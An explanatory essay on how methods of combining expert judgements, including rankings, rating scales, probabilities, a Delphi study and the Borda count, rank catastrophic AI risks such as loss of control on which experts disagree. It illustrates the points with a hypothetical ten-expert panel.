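# How methods of combining expert judgements treat catastrophic AI risks on which experts are divided

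## Expert panels, rankings and risks that divide them

Governments, standards bodies and companies often ask panels of experts which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention first. Each expert answers separately, and the organisers combine the answers into one list. The method they use hardly matters if the experts roughly agree, but it matters a lot for a risk like loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts rate that risk as extreme and others think it hardly belongs on the list, so the same answers can put it at the top or the bottom, depending on the method.

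A *divisive risk* is one that some experts on a panel rate as extreme and others dismiss. A risk can be uncertain without being divisive. If all ten members of a panel give a risk a 5% chance, they don't know whether it will happen, but they agree on how likely it is, and any sensible way of combining their answers gives 5%. If half of them say 10% and the other half say practically zero, someone has to decide how to combine their answers. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure for turning many experts' answers into one ranking or number.

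### Why anyone wants a short list

People ask for short lists of risks because they can't work on everything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes this limit into account in its guide for organisations that develop or use AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which it is now revising. In the chapter *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It warns that organisations that expect to remove all risk can waste scarce resources and make triage, the sorting of problems by urgency, impractical. The risks that an organisation judges highest should get the most urgent attention and the most thorough treatment, and low ones can wait. A high rating can also affect whether work on a system continues. Where an AI system presents an unacceptable level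 of risk, for instance because catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises developers to stop developing and deploying it until they can manage the danger.

That advice concerns organisations judging their own AI systems. NIST applies similar thinking to a whole enterprise in a draft it opened for comment in October 2026 with the bulletin *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026). Under the draft, staff express cybersecurity, privacy, supply-chain and other technology risks in common terms so that executives can divide resources among competing risks.

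The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, set up an Expert Group on AI Futures in 2023 and surveyed its members on 43 possible future risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2024). By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members, its list had 38 risks, and a report on the ten most important was in draft, according to the record of a later meeting (OECD, 2024). *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), published that November, lists the ten, which include more sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power and incidents in critical systems.

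At the June meeting, the group's leaders proposed looking more closely at topics on which members disagreed, and gave loss of control as an example. Members also disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed human intelligence across a broad range of contexts. Several wanted a separate line of work on it, while several others thought it already got too much attention.

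Regulators have mostly not said how a panel should deal with such a split. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend that developers of the most advanced AI assess "systemic" risks, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the methods remain largely undefined. They find no ready answer in research on catastrophic AI risk either. Writers in that field usually handle disagreement implicitly, by discussing it in prose or exploring several scenarios, which gives little help to a policymaker who has to choose among the scenarios.

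### Three kinds of answer

An organiser can ask experts for rankings, scores or probabilities. Each kind of answer leaves out some information, so this choice limits which rules the organiser can later use to combine the answers.

A ranking records the order of risks, but not how likely each one is or how far apart they are. Suppose an expert thinks that risk X has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, risk A 2% and risk B 1.5%. She considers X fifteen times as likely as A to cause one, and A only a third more likely than B, but her ranking shows only that X is one place above A and A one place above B. She would give the same ranking if she put X at 2.1%. She would also give it if all her probabilities were a thousand times lower, although a government might then reasonably spend its money on something other than AI.

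A score places each risk on a fixed scale. In the OECD survey, members rated the importance of every item from 0 to 10. A 2 meant an issue of marginal importance for governments, a 4 a somewhat important one, an 8 one of the most important and a 10 the most important of all. A second scale covered actionability, roughly how much a group of like-minded governments could do about the item. Unlike a strict ranking, scores allow ties and gaps between risks. But the step from 4 to 6 may not be as big as the step from 8 to 10, and two experts who both give a 7 may not mean the same thing. The importance scale also combines two judgements, since the OECD told members to weigh the size of the impact and its probability together. One member's 7 may reflect a near-certain moderate harm and another's a remote chance of disaster, and the two judgements can't be recovered from the score alone.

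Rating scales also have too little range for probabilities that differ widely. If the expert above scored the risks in proportion to her probabilities and gave X a 10, A would get about 0.7 and B 0.5. On the OECD's wording, that would put a 2% chance of catastrophe well below "marginal importance", which is surely not what she thinks.

OECD staff also calculated the variance of each item's scores, a measure of how far the answers spread around their mean. Suppose ten members all give one risk a 4, while another risk gets four 10s and six 0s. Both average 4, "somewhat important", though none of the ten members would describe the second risk that way. The variance is 0 for the first risk and 24 for the second.

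Unlike a ranking, a probability shows how far apart the first and second risks are. But it requires a precisely defined event, with a deadline and a threshold of harm. A *catastrophic outcome* is harm above such a threshold, which one study sets at more than a million deaths and another at human extinction. An expert's probability for the first can't be used as an estimate of the second. The probability also doesn't distinguish harm just above the threshold from harm far above it, which is a real loss under NIST's definition of risk. Nor does it show what the estimate is based on, since 2% may rest on decades of accident records or on a hunch. And an organiser who insists on probabilities will collect answers like 0.1% from people who may have no steady sense of how that differs from 0.01%.

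If all the harms are equally bad, an organiser can work out the ranking from the probabilities, but cannot recover the probabilities from the ranking. An organiser who collects only rankings therefore cannot average probabilities later. The OECD collected scores, but in 2024 its foresight unit also planned a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind to put probabilities on possible AI developments. The exercise would compare the experts' figures with those of superforecasters, who are generalists selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

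Organisers also have to decide how to question the panel. In a *Delphi study*, the experts answer in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds they see the panel's answers and reasons, and they may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They hold that the procedure reduces conformity and deference to status, and that it removes disagreements that come only from a misunderstood definition. Any disagreement that remains after the last round is then more likely to be real. But a Delphi study is not an aggregation rule, so the organisers may still have to decide how to combine conflicting answers.

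### A panel of ten

The effect of a rule is easiest to see in a small example that can be checked by hand. In this hypothetical panel, ten experts assess five risks (X, A, B, C and D). Each expert states the probability that each risk will cause a catastrophe within a fixed period, and every catastrophe would be equally bad.

| Risk | Three experts | Seven experts |
|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 0.1% |
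| A | 2% | 2% |
| B | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| C | 1% | 1% |
| D | 0.5% | 0.5% |

So three experts rank the risks X, A, B, C, D, and seven rank them A, B, C, D, X. X is the divisive risk, and the alarmed experts' figure for it is 300 times the dismissive experts' figure. ("Alarmed" and "dismissive" describe the answers here. Either group may be right.)

This panel is simpler than any real one. No expert's estimate for X falls between 0.1% and 30%, and nobody adjusts an answer to influence the result. Because the catastrophes are equally bad, ranking the risks by probability gives the same order as ranking them by expected harm (probability times the size of the harm). All ten experts rank A above B, B above C and C above D, so any rule that respects unanimous agreement must do the same. Leaving ties aside, this usefully limits the possible rankings to five, one for each position X can take.

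For each rule, it is useful to know where X ranks and how many of the ten experts must hold the alarmed view before X ranks first.

For the second question, suppose the experts join the alarmed group one at a time, each adopting its 30%. All ten lists rank X last when nobody is in the group and first when everybody is. Any rule that produces a ranking and respects unanimity must therefore move X to the top at some point along the way. The number of alarmed experts needed for this is a rough measure of how much power the rule gives to a minority, with a lower number meaning more power.

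Under a rule that uses only rankings, neither answer can depend on the 30% figure, because the alarmed experts would submit the same rankings if their estimate were 2.1%. The 0.1% figure has no effect either, since the dismissive experts would submit the same rankings at 0.4% or one in a billion. Readers who think the 30% is a considered estimate will see this as a weakness, while those who suspect that the three alarmed experts named a big number to get noticed will see it as an advantage.

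### Two ways to be wrong about X

If the three are right and X has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, ranking it last hides by far the largest danger of the five because most of the experts dismissed it. If the seven are right and X is ranked first, the least likely catastrophe of the five gets the most urgent attention because a few experts insisted on it. A then has to wait, although all ten experts give it twenty times the probability that the seven give X.

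Sensible experts may dismiss a risk because the evidence for it is thin, but evidence can be thin because the tools for measuring the risk are poor. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews experiments on properties that could contribute to loss of control. The reviewers found only weak plausibility, which they attribute to immature methods for testing AI systems, and they do not conclude that the risk is low. NIST makes the general point that failing to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

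Experts can also push a risk up the list for reasons that have little to do with its size. Some members of the OECD group thought that people lean towards what they already know, and that this had strengthened some of the early survey responses on AI safety. At the June 2024 meeting, one member argued that large technology companies often drive talk of AGI to help secure funding. Another wanted the group to begin with the risks that had the best evidence and the largest impact. These are fair worries about a false alarm, but the majority on a panel that was about to overlook a real danger would probably raise much the same ones.

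Bengio and colleagues call the corresponding problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Waiting also does not reliably show which mistake a panel has made. If the period ends without X, the evidence favours the seven by a factor of only about 1.4, because they gave that outcome a 99.9% chance and the three gave it 70%. If X happens, the evidence favours the three by a factor of 300, but it comes after the catastrophe that the list should have helped to prevent.

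## How divided AI experts are about catastrophe, and how surveys summarise it

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 1,321 answers to one version of the question. The median (middle) answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. A journalist could therefore accurately report that AI researchers put the chance of such a disaster at one in twenty, or at about one in six.

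The two figures are so far apart because the researchers disagreed. Half of them answered 5% or less. Even if everyone in that half had said exactly 5%, the other half would have needed to average about 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%.

Concern about existential risk can look even smaller when a survey asks a different question. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 people who work on AI to name the one thing about it that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The result doesn't support that headline, because respondents could name only one worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about malicious use, the most common answer at 11%.

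### Twenty-four risks and five levels of harm

Setting priorities among many risks requires estimates on a common scale, which Saeri and colleagues sought in their Delphi study. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They answered between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. From the second round on, the survey form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved work but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

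The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 include exposure to toxic content and *misalignment*, in which AI systems act against human goals or values. Misalignment is probably the closest of the 24 to loss of control.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. MIT FutureTech, one of the two research groups behind the study, defines the levels as follows for physical harm and financial loss.

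| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

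The full scale covers eight other kinds of harm. For democracy, level 5 means global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in, and for privacy it means a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level. A loss of $100 billion therefore counts as catastrophic in this study even if nobody dies.

The experts filled in the scale for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

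### The order depends on the summary

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. For their list of the most severe risks, though, Saeri and colleagues used mean severity, which is the average level of harm weighted by its probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* includes a worked example. Suppose a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Its score is

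0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

The table shows the five risks that scored highest, with misalignment added for comparison. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Experts in the field |
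|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 71 |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | | 125 |

The 17% figure for misalignment is inferred from Saeri and colleagues' report that mitigation lowers the chance by 8 percentage points, to 9%. Because both numbers are rounded, the chance without mitigation could be anywhere from 16% to 18%.

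False information has a higher mean severity than misalignment, but its chance of catastrophe is about four percentage points lower. It ranks seventh at best on chance of catastrophe, because governance failure, at about 14%, also moves above it. A ministry that could fund work on only one of false information and misalignment would choose false information if it went by mean severity, and misalignment if it went by the chance of catastrophe.

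The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points in mean severity, and the intervals for all five chances of catastrophe overlap, so a slightly different set of experts could easily have produced another order.

The experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most, which gives another ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (the loss of any shared picture of the facts) tied at 21.6%. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but not by concern. Overreliance on AI was eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may stand out more, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

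The estimates also depend on the policy assumed. Under pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, but the chance of catastrophe fell unevenly. It dropped by 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics, to 7%, and was also below 10% for misalignment. It was 12% for environmental harm, for dangerous capabilities, and for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. An organiser ranking the dangers that remain after sensible precautions would therefore put environmental harm above misalignment.

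The study's website ranks the risks in more than one way. The summary page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the five risks with the highest mean severity, including false information. The severity chart in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* sorts the risks by their "catastrophic" percentage by default, but visitors can switch it to mean severity. Another chart plots the chance of substantial harm or worse.

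### How a five-point scale compresses catastrophe

False information had a higher mean severity than misalignment, despite its lower chance of catastrophe, because mean severity covers all outcomes and the experts expected false information's non-catastrophic outcomes to be somewhat worse. With catastrophe excluded, its mean severity was (3.44 − 0.128 × 5) ÷ (1 − 0.128), or about 3.2, slightly worse than "substantial". The same calculation gives about 3.1 for dangerous capabilities and at most 3.1 for misalignment.

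Averaging scores on a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") can rank a possible catastrophe below a certain but much smaller harm. A risk that is certain to do "severe" harm, which can mean as little as $100 million in losses, scores 4. A risk with an even chance of "catastrophic" or "negligible" harm scores 3, the average of 5 and 1, though it may carry a 50% chance of a million deaths. A risk that is certain to cause between 1 and 99 casualties also scores 3.

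This happens because the levels rise in equal steps while the harms multiply. Each level on the financial scale is roughly a hundred times the one below, so averaging the levels is a bit like averaging the number of zeros in the loss. If a coin toss decides between a loss of $10,000 (four zeros) and a loss of $100 billion (eleven zeros), the average loss is about $50 billion. But the average number of zeros is seven and a half, which corresponds to about $32 million, only a "substantial" loss on the scale.

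No level on the scale matches the $50 billion average, because the scale jumps from $10 billion to $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally started level 5 at $10 billion, but raised the threshold after pilot tests because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year.

A scale like this is still useful because it lets experts compare harms that have no common unit, such as deaths and damage to democracy. Saeri and colleagues consider some imprecision unavoidable when a single scale covers 24 kinds of risk. A government may also have good reason to care about ordinary harms that are nearly certain to happen. But anyone who reads mean severity as a measure of expected harm will badly underestimate risks whose danger lies mostly in the worst case.

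Reporting the chance of catastrophe separately solves only part of the problem, because level 5 runs from a million deaths to the extinction of about eight billion people, roughly 8,000 times as many. An expert who fears $100 billion in losses from cyberattacks and another who fears extinction may both put 17 points on "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples within a level may not be equally severe. For instance, level 5 includes both authoritarian lock-in and a million deaths, but they think lock-in might be closer to more than 100 million deaths.

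Level 5 is so wide that similar figures from different surveys can also easily be misread as agreement. The 2023 survey's mean of 16.2% is the estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time in the future. The Delphi study's 17% for misalignment is the estimated chance of a far smaller disaster within five years.

### How far apart the experts are

Saeri and colleagues found that the Delphi experts mostly agreed on the middle of the scale, with median scores for expected harm clustering around "substantial", but that they "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record to anchor an estimate (misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and the welfare of AI systems) than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

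The published 95% intervals allow a rough estimate of how much the experts disagree. They describe the uncertainty in the panel's mean, which varies much less than individual answers do. Dividing an interval's width by 3.92 gives the standard error of the mean, and multiplying that by the square root of the number of experts gives the standard deviation of their answers. This is about 27 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, which had 120 experts, about 29 for power centralisation and about 20 for false information. If some experts in a field skipped the question, the true figures are a little lower.

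Those standard deviations are large next to means of 21.5%, 18.0% and 12.8%. Since no answer can be below zero, some must be far above the mean, with many others well below it to balance them. On the invented example panel, the ten answers for X have a mean of 9.1% and a standard deviation of 13.7 points, about 1.5 times the mean. On the real panel, the ratio is 1.6 for power centralisation and 1.2 for dangerous capabilities. By this crude measure, the two panels are about equally lopsided, although a standard deviation can't show whether the experts form two camps or spread out gradually from near zero to very high.

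Some of the written comments on misalignment are hard to reconcile. One expert expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably and independently complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought a catastrophe from undetected misalignment "quite likely" without new safeguards. Another didn't think any AI tool was yet advanced enough to create its own goals. A third expected many narrow systems to go wrong in many small ways, and so gave less extreme answers than someone expecting a single superintelligence would.

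Such differences remained after three rounds of feedback. Saeri and colleagues counted answers as a consensus if at least 90% fell within one point of the median. They applied this test to questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not to severity, because each expert had given a distribution for severity instead of a single rating.

### Who rated which risk

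The experts rated severity only for the risks in which they had declared expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. A good argument for this rule is that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. But someone who considers misalignment science fiction has little reason to list it as a field of expertise. Of the 272 experts, 125 listed it, and nobody knows how the other 147 would have rated it.

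The effect could be large. If five of the seven dismissive experts on the example panel declined to rate X, the three alarmed experts would outnumber the remaining two, and the mean for X would double from 9% to 18% without anyone changing their mind.

The filter could also lower a risk's ratings, if the people who know it best have learned to take it less seriously. Saeri and colleagues suspect instead that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas. Their question about top concerns partly checks this, because it let every expert choose from all 24 risks. Weapons and power centralisation stayed near the top, so specialists' worries about their own fields probably don't explain the high ratings of those two.

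Each risk had its own set of raters, so the severity list compares answers from 24 overlapping panels. The 34 people who rated environmental harm may use the word "catastrophic" more or less readily than the 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks, and any such difference would appear in the ranking as a difference in the severity of the risks.

Selection began earlier, with who joined the study. The team invited 826 experts through channels it could track, and 163 of them (about 20%) completed the survey. Others signed up through a public form. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. They add that 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America and 68% were men.

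### How literally to take the percentages

The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, whom Saeri and colleagues did not select for a record of accurate forecasts. The team notes that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments ran from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they were for a catastrophe with 800 million deaths, while the study's threshold was one million, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The team also considers its results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This is a weak check, because the platform question it cites covers an event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, a death toll a thousand times lower than the study's.

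It is also unclear whether the experts were estimating the harm that AI adds or all harm in which AI plays a part, a problem one panellist raised in the comments. Vasco Grilo, a reader, raised a related one in reply to Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. He suggested that if the probabilities would be much the same for all sources of risk, AI may not have increased the dangers but only become associated with them, because people are building it into practically everything. Cybercriminals, for example, would do a great deal of damage without AI.

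The categories also overlap. Dangerous capabilities include those of misaligned systems, and the definition of misalignment refers to AI systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power. One scenario in which an AI system escapes control can therefore count towards both. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers advise against combining the 24 probabilities into one overall figure, partly because of this overlap. Overlap can also distort a list of top concerns. An expert who mainly fears loss of control might use two of her three choices on it, or two experts who share that fear might choose different categories.

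### Why nobody ranked all 24 risks

This panel's data can't be used to test different ranking rules. The experts never ranked the 24 risks, and because each expert rated the severity of only some of them, a full ranking can't be derived from their ratings.

Saeri and colleagues had practical reasons for not asking experts to rank all 24 risks. A full ranking is hard to produce, and its lower places tend to be noise. Experts in the pilot tests found it artificial to rank anything beyond the first few. Choosing three resembles what decision-makers do when they set priorities.

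These are sensible reasons, but answers to a top-three question don't show whether an expert ranked a risk fourth or dismissed it altogether. On the example panel, the three alarmed experts would choose X, A and B, and the seven dismissive experts would choose A, B and C. A and B would get ten votes each, C seven, X three and D none. X would still come fourth with three votes if the seven dismissive experts considered it nearly as likely as C. X also couldn't come first outright. Even if all ten experts gave it a 30% chance and chose it, it would tie with A and B at ten votes each.

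## The case for adding up ranks (Borda scoring)

If every expert ranks every risk, the simplest way to combine the lists is to convert ranks to points and add them up. Each expert gives a risk one point for every risk ranked below it, so with five risks a first place earns four points and a last place none. A risk's total is its *Borda score*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In his memoir, translated into English as *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (1953), Borda objected that in elections where each voter names only one candidate, the winner may be someone most voters like less than a rival.

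For a panel of n experts and m risks, the formula is

Borda score = sum over all experts of (m − the risk's rank) = n × (m − the risk's average rank).

Since n and m are the same for every risk, sorting risks by Borda score gives the same order as sorting them by average rank. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) builds this equivalence into its definition of the score. An organiser who sorts risks by average rank is therefore using Borda's method, even if they don't know it.

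On the example panel, three experts rank the risks X, A, B, C, D and seven rank them A, B, C, D, X.

| Risk | Points from the three | Points from the seven | Borda score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 28 | 37 | 1.3 |
| B | 6 | 21 | 27 | 2.3 |
| C | 3 | 14 | 17 | 3.3 |
| X | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3.8 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4.3 |

X comes fourth, above D, even though seven of the ten experts rank D higher. This is because the three alarmed experts put X four places above D, while the other seven put it only one place below.

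### Why its defenders prefer it

An expert who can't say whether loss of control has a 3% or a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe may still be sure that it worries her more than toxic content does, and that is all she needs to rank the two. Experts who rank risks don't have to agree on what "severe" or "7 out of 10" means, and none of them can gain influence by naming an extreme number.

The method also uses the whole ranking. In *Selecting a voting method*, the mathematician Saari (2022) imagines choosing among five surgeons by counting how often each comes first on a list of criteria. Sue, who is second on every criterion, scores nothing and finishes below Pat, who has the nicest office but is the worst on everything else. Saari thinks elections that count only first choices have the same flaw, and a risk panel that counted only first places would have it too.

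A risk's Borda score is also the total number of votes it would get if the panel compared it with each of the other risks. X would get three votes against each of its four rivals, which makes 12. Saari finds that, because of this link to pairwise votes, the Borda count produces fewer contradictions between the ranking of a full list and the rankings of its parts than any other system of fixed points for places. With seven options, counting only first places allows more than 10^50 times as many contradictions as the Borda count does. *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that researchers have recently moved towards the Borda count.

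A more formal defence starts from properties that a fair rule should have. In 1974 the mathematician Peyton Young proved that Borda's rule is the only one with these four:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all risks alike, so swapping two risks' names on every list swaps them in the result.
- Faithfulness: on a panel of one, that expert's top risk wins.
- Consistency: if two separate panels have one or more winners in common, merging the panels makes exactly those risks the winners.
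- Cancellation: if the panel splits evenly on every pair of risks, all the risks tie.

Neutrality and faithfulness rule out very few methods. Consistency is attractive for an international panel, since it would be odd if the European and Asian members each ranked cyberattacks first and the joint list did not. It is also restrictive. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, notes that consistency, together with a few basic conditions, forces the organiser to give points for each place in a ranking. Cancellation then requires the points to rise in equal steps.

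Nitzan and Rubinstein proved a similar result in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*. They replaced faithfulness with monotonicity (roughly, moving a risk up one expert's list can't lower it in the combined ranking). Their version doesn't require each expert's comparisons to form a consistent order, so it also covers panels whose members compare risks two at a time and sometimes contradict themselves.

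When a risk divides experts, the property of Borda scoring to question is cancellation, in which conflicting rankings offset each other. *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, a critic's web page, quotes Dana Mackenzie's account of Saari's argument. In that account, two experts who rank the risks in exactly opposite orders should produce a tie, and so should a group of rankings in which every risk takes each place equally often. Only the Borda count, the argument concludes, meets both conditions.

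Treating opposite rankings as a tie is fair when they express preferences. If one person prefers wine to beer and another prefers beer to wine, neither is mistaken. But experts who rank risks are making estimates. If one says X has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and another says 0.1%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and nobody who had to prepare for X would treat the two answers as cancelling out.

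### How many experts X needs

X comes first on the example panel only if at least nine of the ten experts rank it first. With eight, it ties with A at 32 points. The threshold is this high because each alarmed expert ranks X one place above A, while each dismissive expert ranks it four places below, so one dismissive expert cancels out four alarmed ones.

The same reasoning works for a list of any length. Suppose a share p of the experts rank X first, the rest rank it last, and everyone agrees on the order of the other m − 1 risks, with A at the top. Per expert, X gets p(m − 1) points on average. A gets m − 2 points from each alarmed expert and m − 1 from each dismissive one, which averages (m − 1) − p. So X wins if

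p(m − 1) > (m − 1) − p, that is, if p > (m − 1)/m.

The threshold is 80% for five risks and about 96% for 24. If 272 experts, the size of the Delphi study's panel, ranked all 24 of its risks, 12 dismissive experts could keep X from first place even if the other 260 ranked it first. If there are at least as many risks as experts, a single dismissive expert can deny X an outright win.

X needs this much support only because A gets nearly all the second places. Suppose instead that each expert orders the other risks at random. The average score is always half the maximum, because the total number of points is fixed, and on a large panel X's rivals all get similar scores. X then needs only to beat the average, which takes the support of slightly more than half of the experts. On a panel of ten, one rival will probably score well above average by chance, so X may need another vote or two.

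Real panels fall somewhere between these cases. The Delphi study's five leading risks had almost the same mean severity, which suggests that a divisive risk there might not have faced any one rival that everybody placed near the top. X also needs less support if the sceptics rank it second instead of last. It then needs the support of just over half of the panel, even when everyone agrees about how to rank the other risks.

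### The effect of the list

Adding minor risks to a list can change which major risk comes first. Suppose nine of the ten experts are alarmed, so X wins with 36 points to A's 31. The organisers then decide that D is too vague and split it into seven narrower risks, which every expert ranks where D used to be. The list now has 11 risks, and A beats X by 91 points to 90. No expert has changed their mind about A or X, but the one dismissive expert now has more risks to put between them.

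Splitting X itself has the opposite effect. Suppose the original panel ranks three near-duplicates in place of X, say misalignment, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and all ten experts keep the three next to each other and in the same order. The seven still rank them last, but each now gives the leading version two points for finishing above the other two. That version comes third overall with 32 points, one more than C.

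Results like these violate a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. In an example from Maskin, 45 of 100 voters rank three options x, z, y, and 55 rank them y, x, z. With the points used here, x beats y by 145 to 110. If the 45 move z to the bottom, y wins by 155 to 145, although no voter has changed how they rank x against y.

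Maskin thinks Arrow's condition is too strict. Voters who rank z between x and y probably see a larger gap between x and y than voters who rank z below both, so z's position gives information about how strongly they feel. He proposes a weaker condition, under which the order of two options may depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. Borda's rule meets this condition, so it still prevents the familiar spoiler effect, in which a candidate takes first-choice votes from a similar one and hands the election to somebody else. But a list with seven versions of D can still change the result, because some experts rank those versions between A and X.

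His inference about strength of feeling relies on the assumption that an outside observer has no reason to expect one option's values to be distributed differently from another's. The inference fails on the example panel. The seven experts place three risks between A and X and the other three place none, so the seven appear to see the bigger gap. But the seven's probabilities for A and X differ by only 1.9 percentage points, while the three's differ by 28. The ratios between the probabilities are similar (20 and 15), but expected harm depends on the difference. The assumption is reasonable for a rule chosen before anyone knows what it will rank, but much less reasonable for a list on which one risk is known to attract estimates from near zero to 30%.

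### Ranking a rival last

Borda's rule prevents experts from exaggerating a number, but they can still rank a risk higher or lower than they honestly would. Suppose seven experts honestly rank the risks X, A, B, C, D and three honestly rank them A, X, B, C, D. X wins by 37 points to 33. If the three want A to get the funding, they can move X from second to last, which reduces X's score to 28 and makes A the winner.

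The seven may anticipate this and rank A last in return. B then wins with 30 points to X's 28 and A's 12, although all ten experts actually consider B the third most serious risk.

Ranking a rival last is more effective on a longer list. Moving a rival from second to last lowers its score by three points when there are five risks and by 22 when there are 24. A Delphi study might make this tactic easier, because experts who see the panel's answers between rounds can work out which rival to push down.

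Saari replies that people can manipulate every reasonable voting rule when there are three or more options. Among systems that give fixed points for places, he found that people are least likely to manipulate the Borda count successfully, though he had expected the opposite. But the comparison covers only systems of that type, so it doesn't show that Borda's rule is harder to manipulate than, for example, comparing risks pair by pair. Maskin adds that people have more reason to misstate numerical scores than ranks. Even with only two options, they have a reason to exaggerate a score, whereas they can misstate a ranking only by voting against the option they prefer.

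How much this matters depends on what panel members have to gain from ranking a rival risk lower than they think it deserves. Academics filling in an anonymous survey have little to gain, but officials whose budgets depend on the list have more.

### Scoring only the top few

Few people can rank 24 risks with any care, as the Delphi team found in its pilot tests. A common solution is to ask each expert for a short ranked list and give no points to risks left off it. Saari used this method when he chaired a committee at Northwestern University that had to hire four people from over 1,000 applicants. Each member ranked four candidates, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The department was divided, but it unanimously accepted the result of the first vote.

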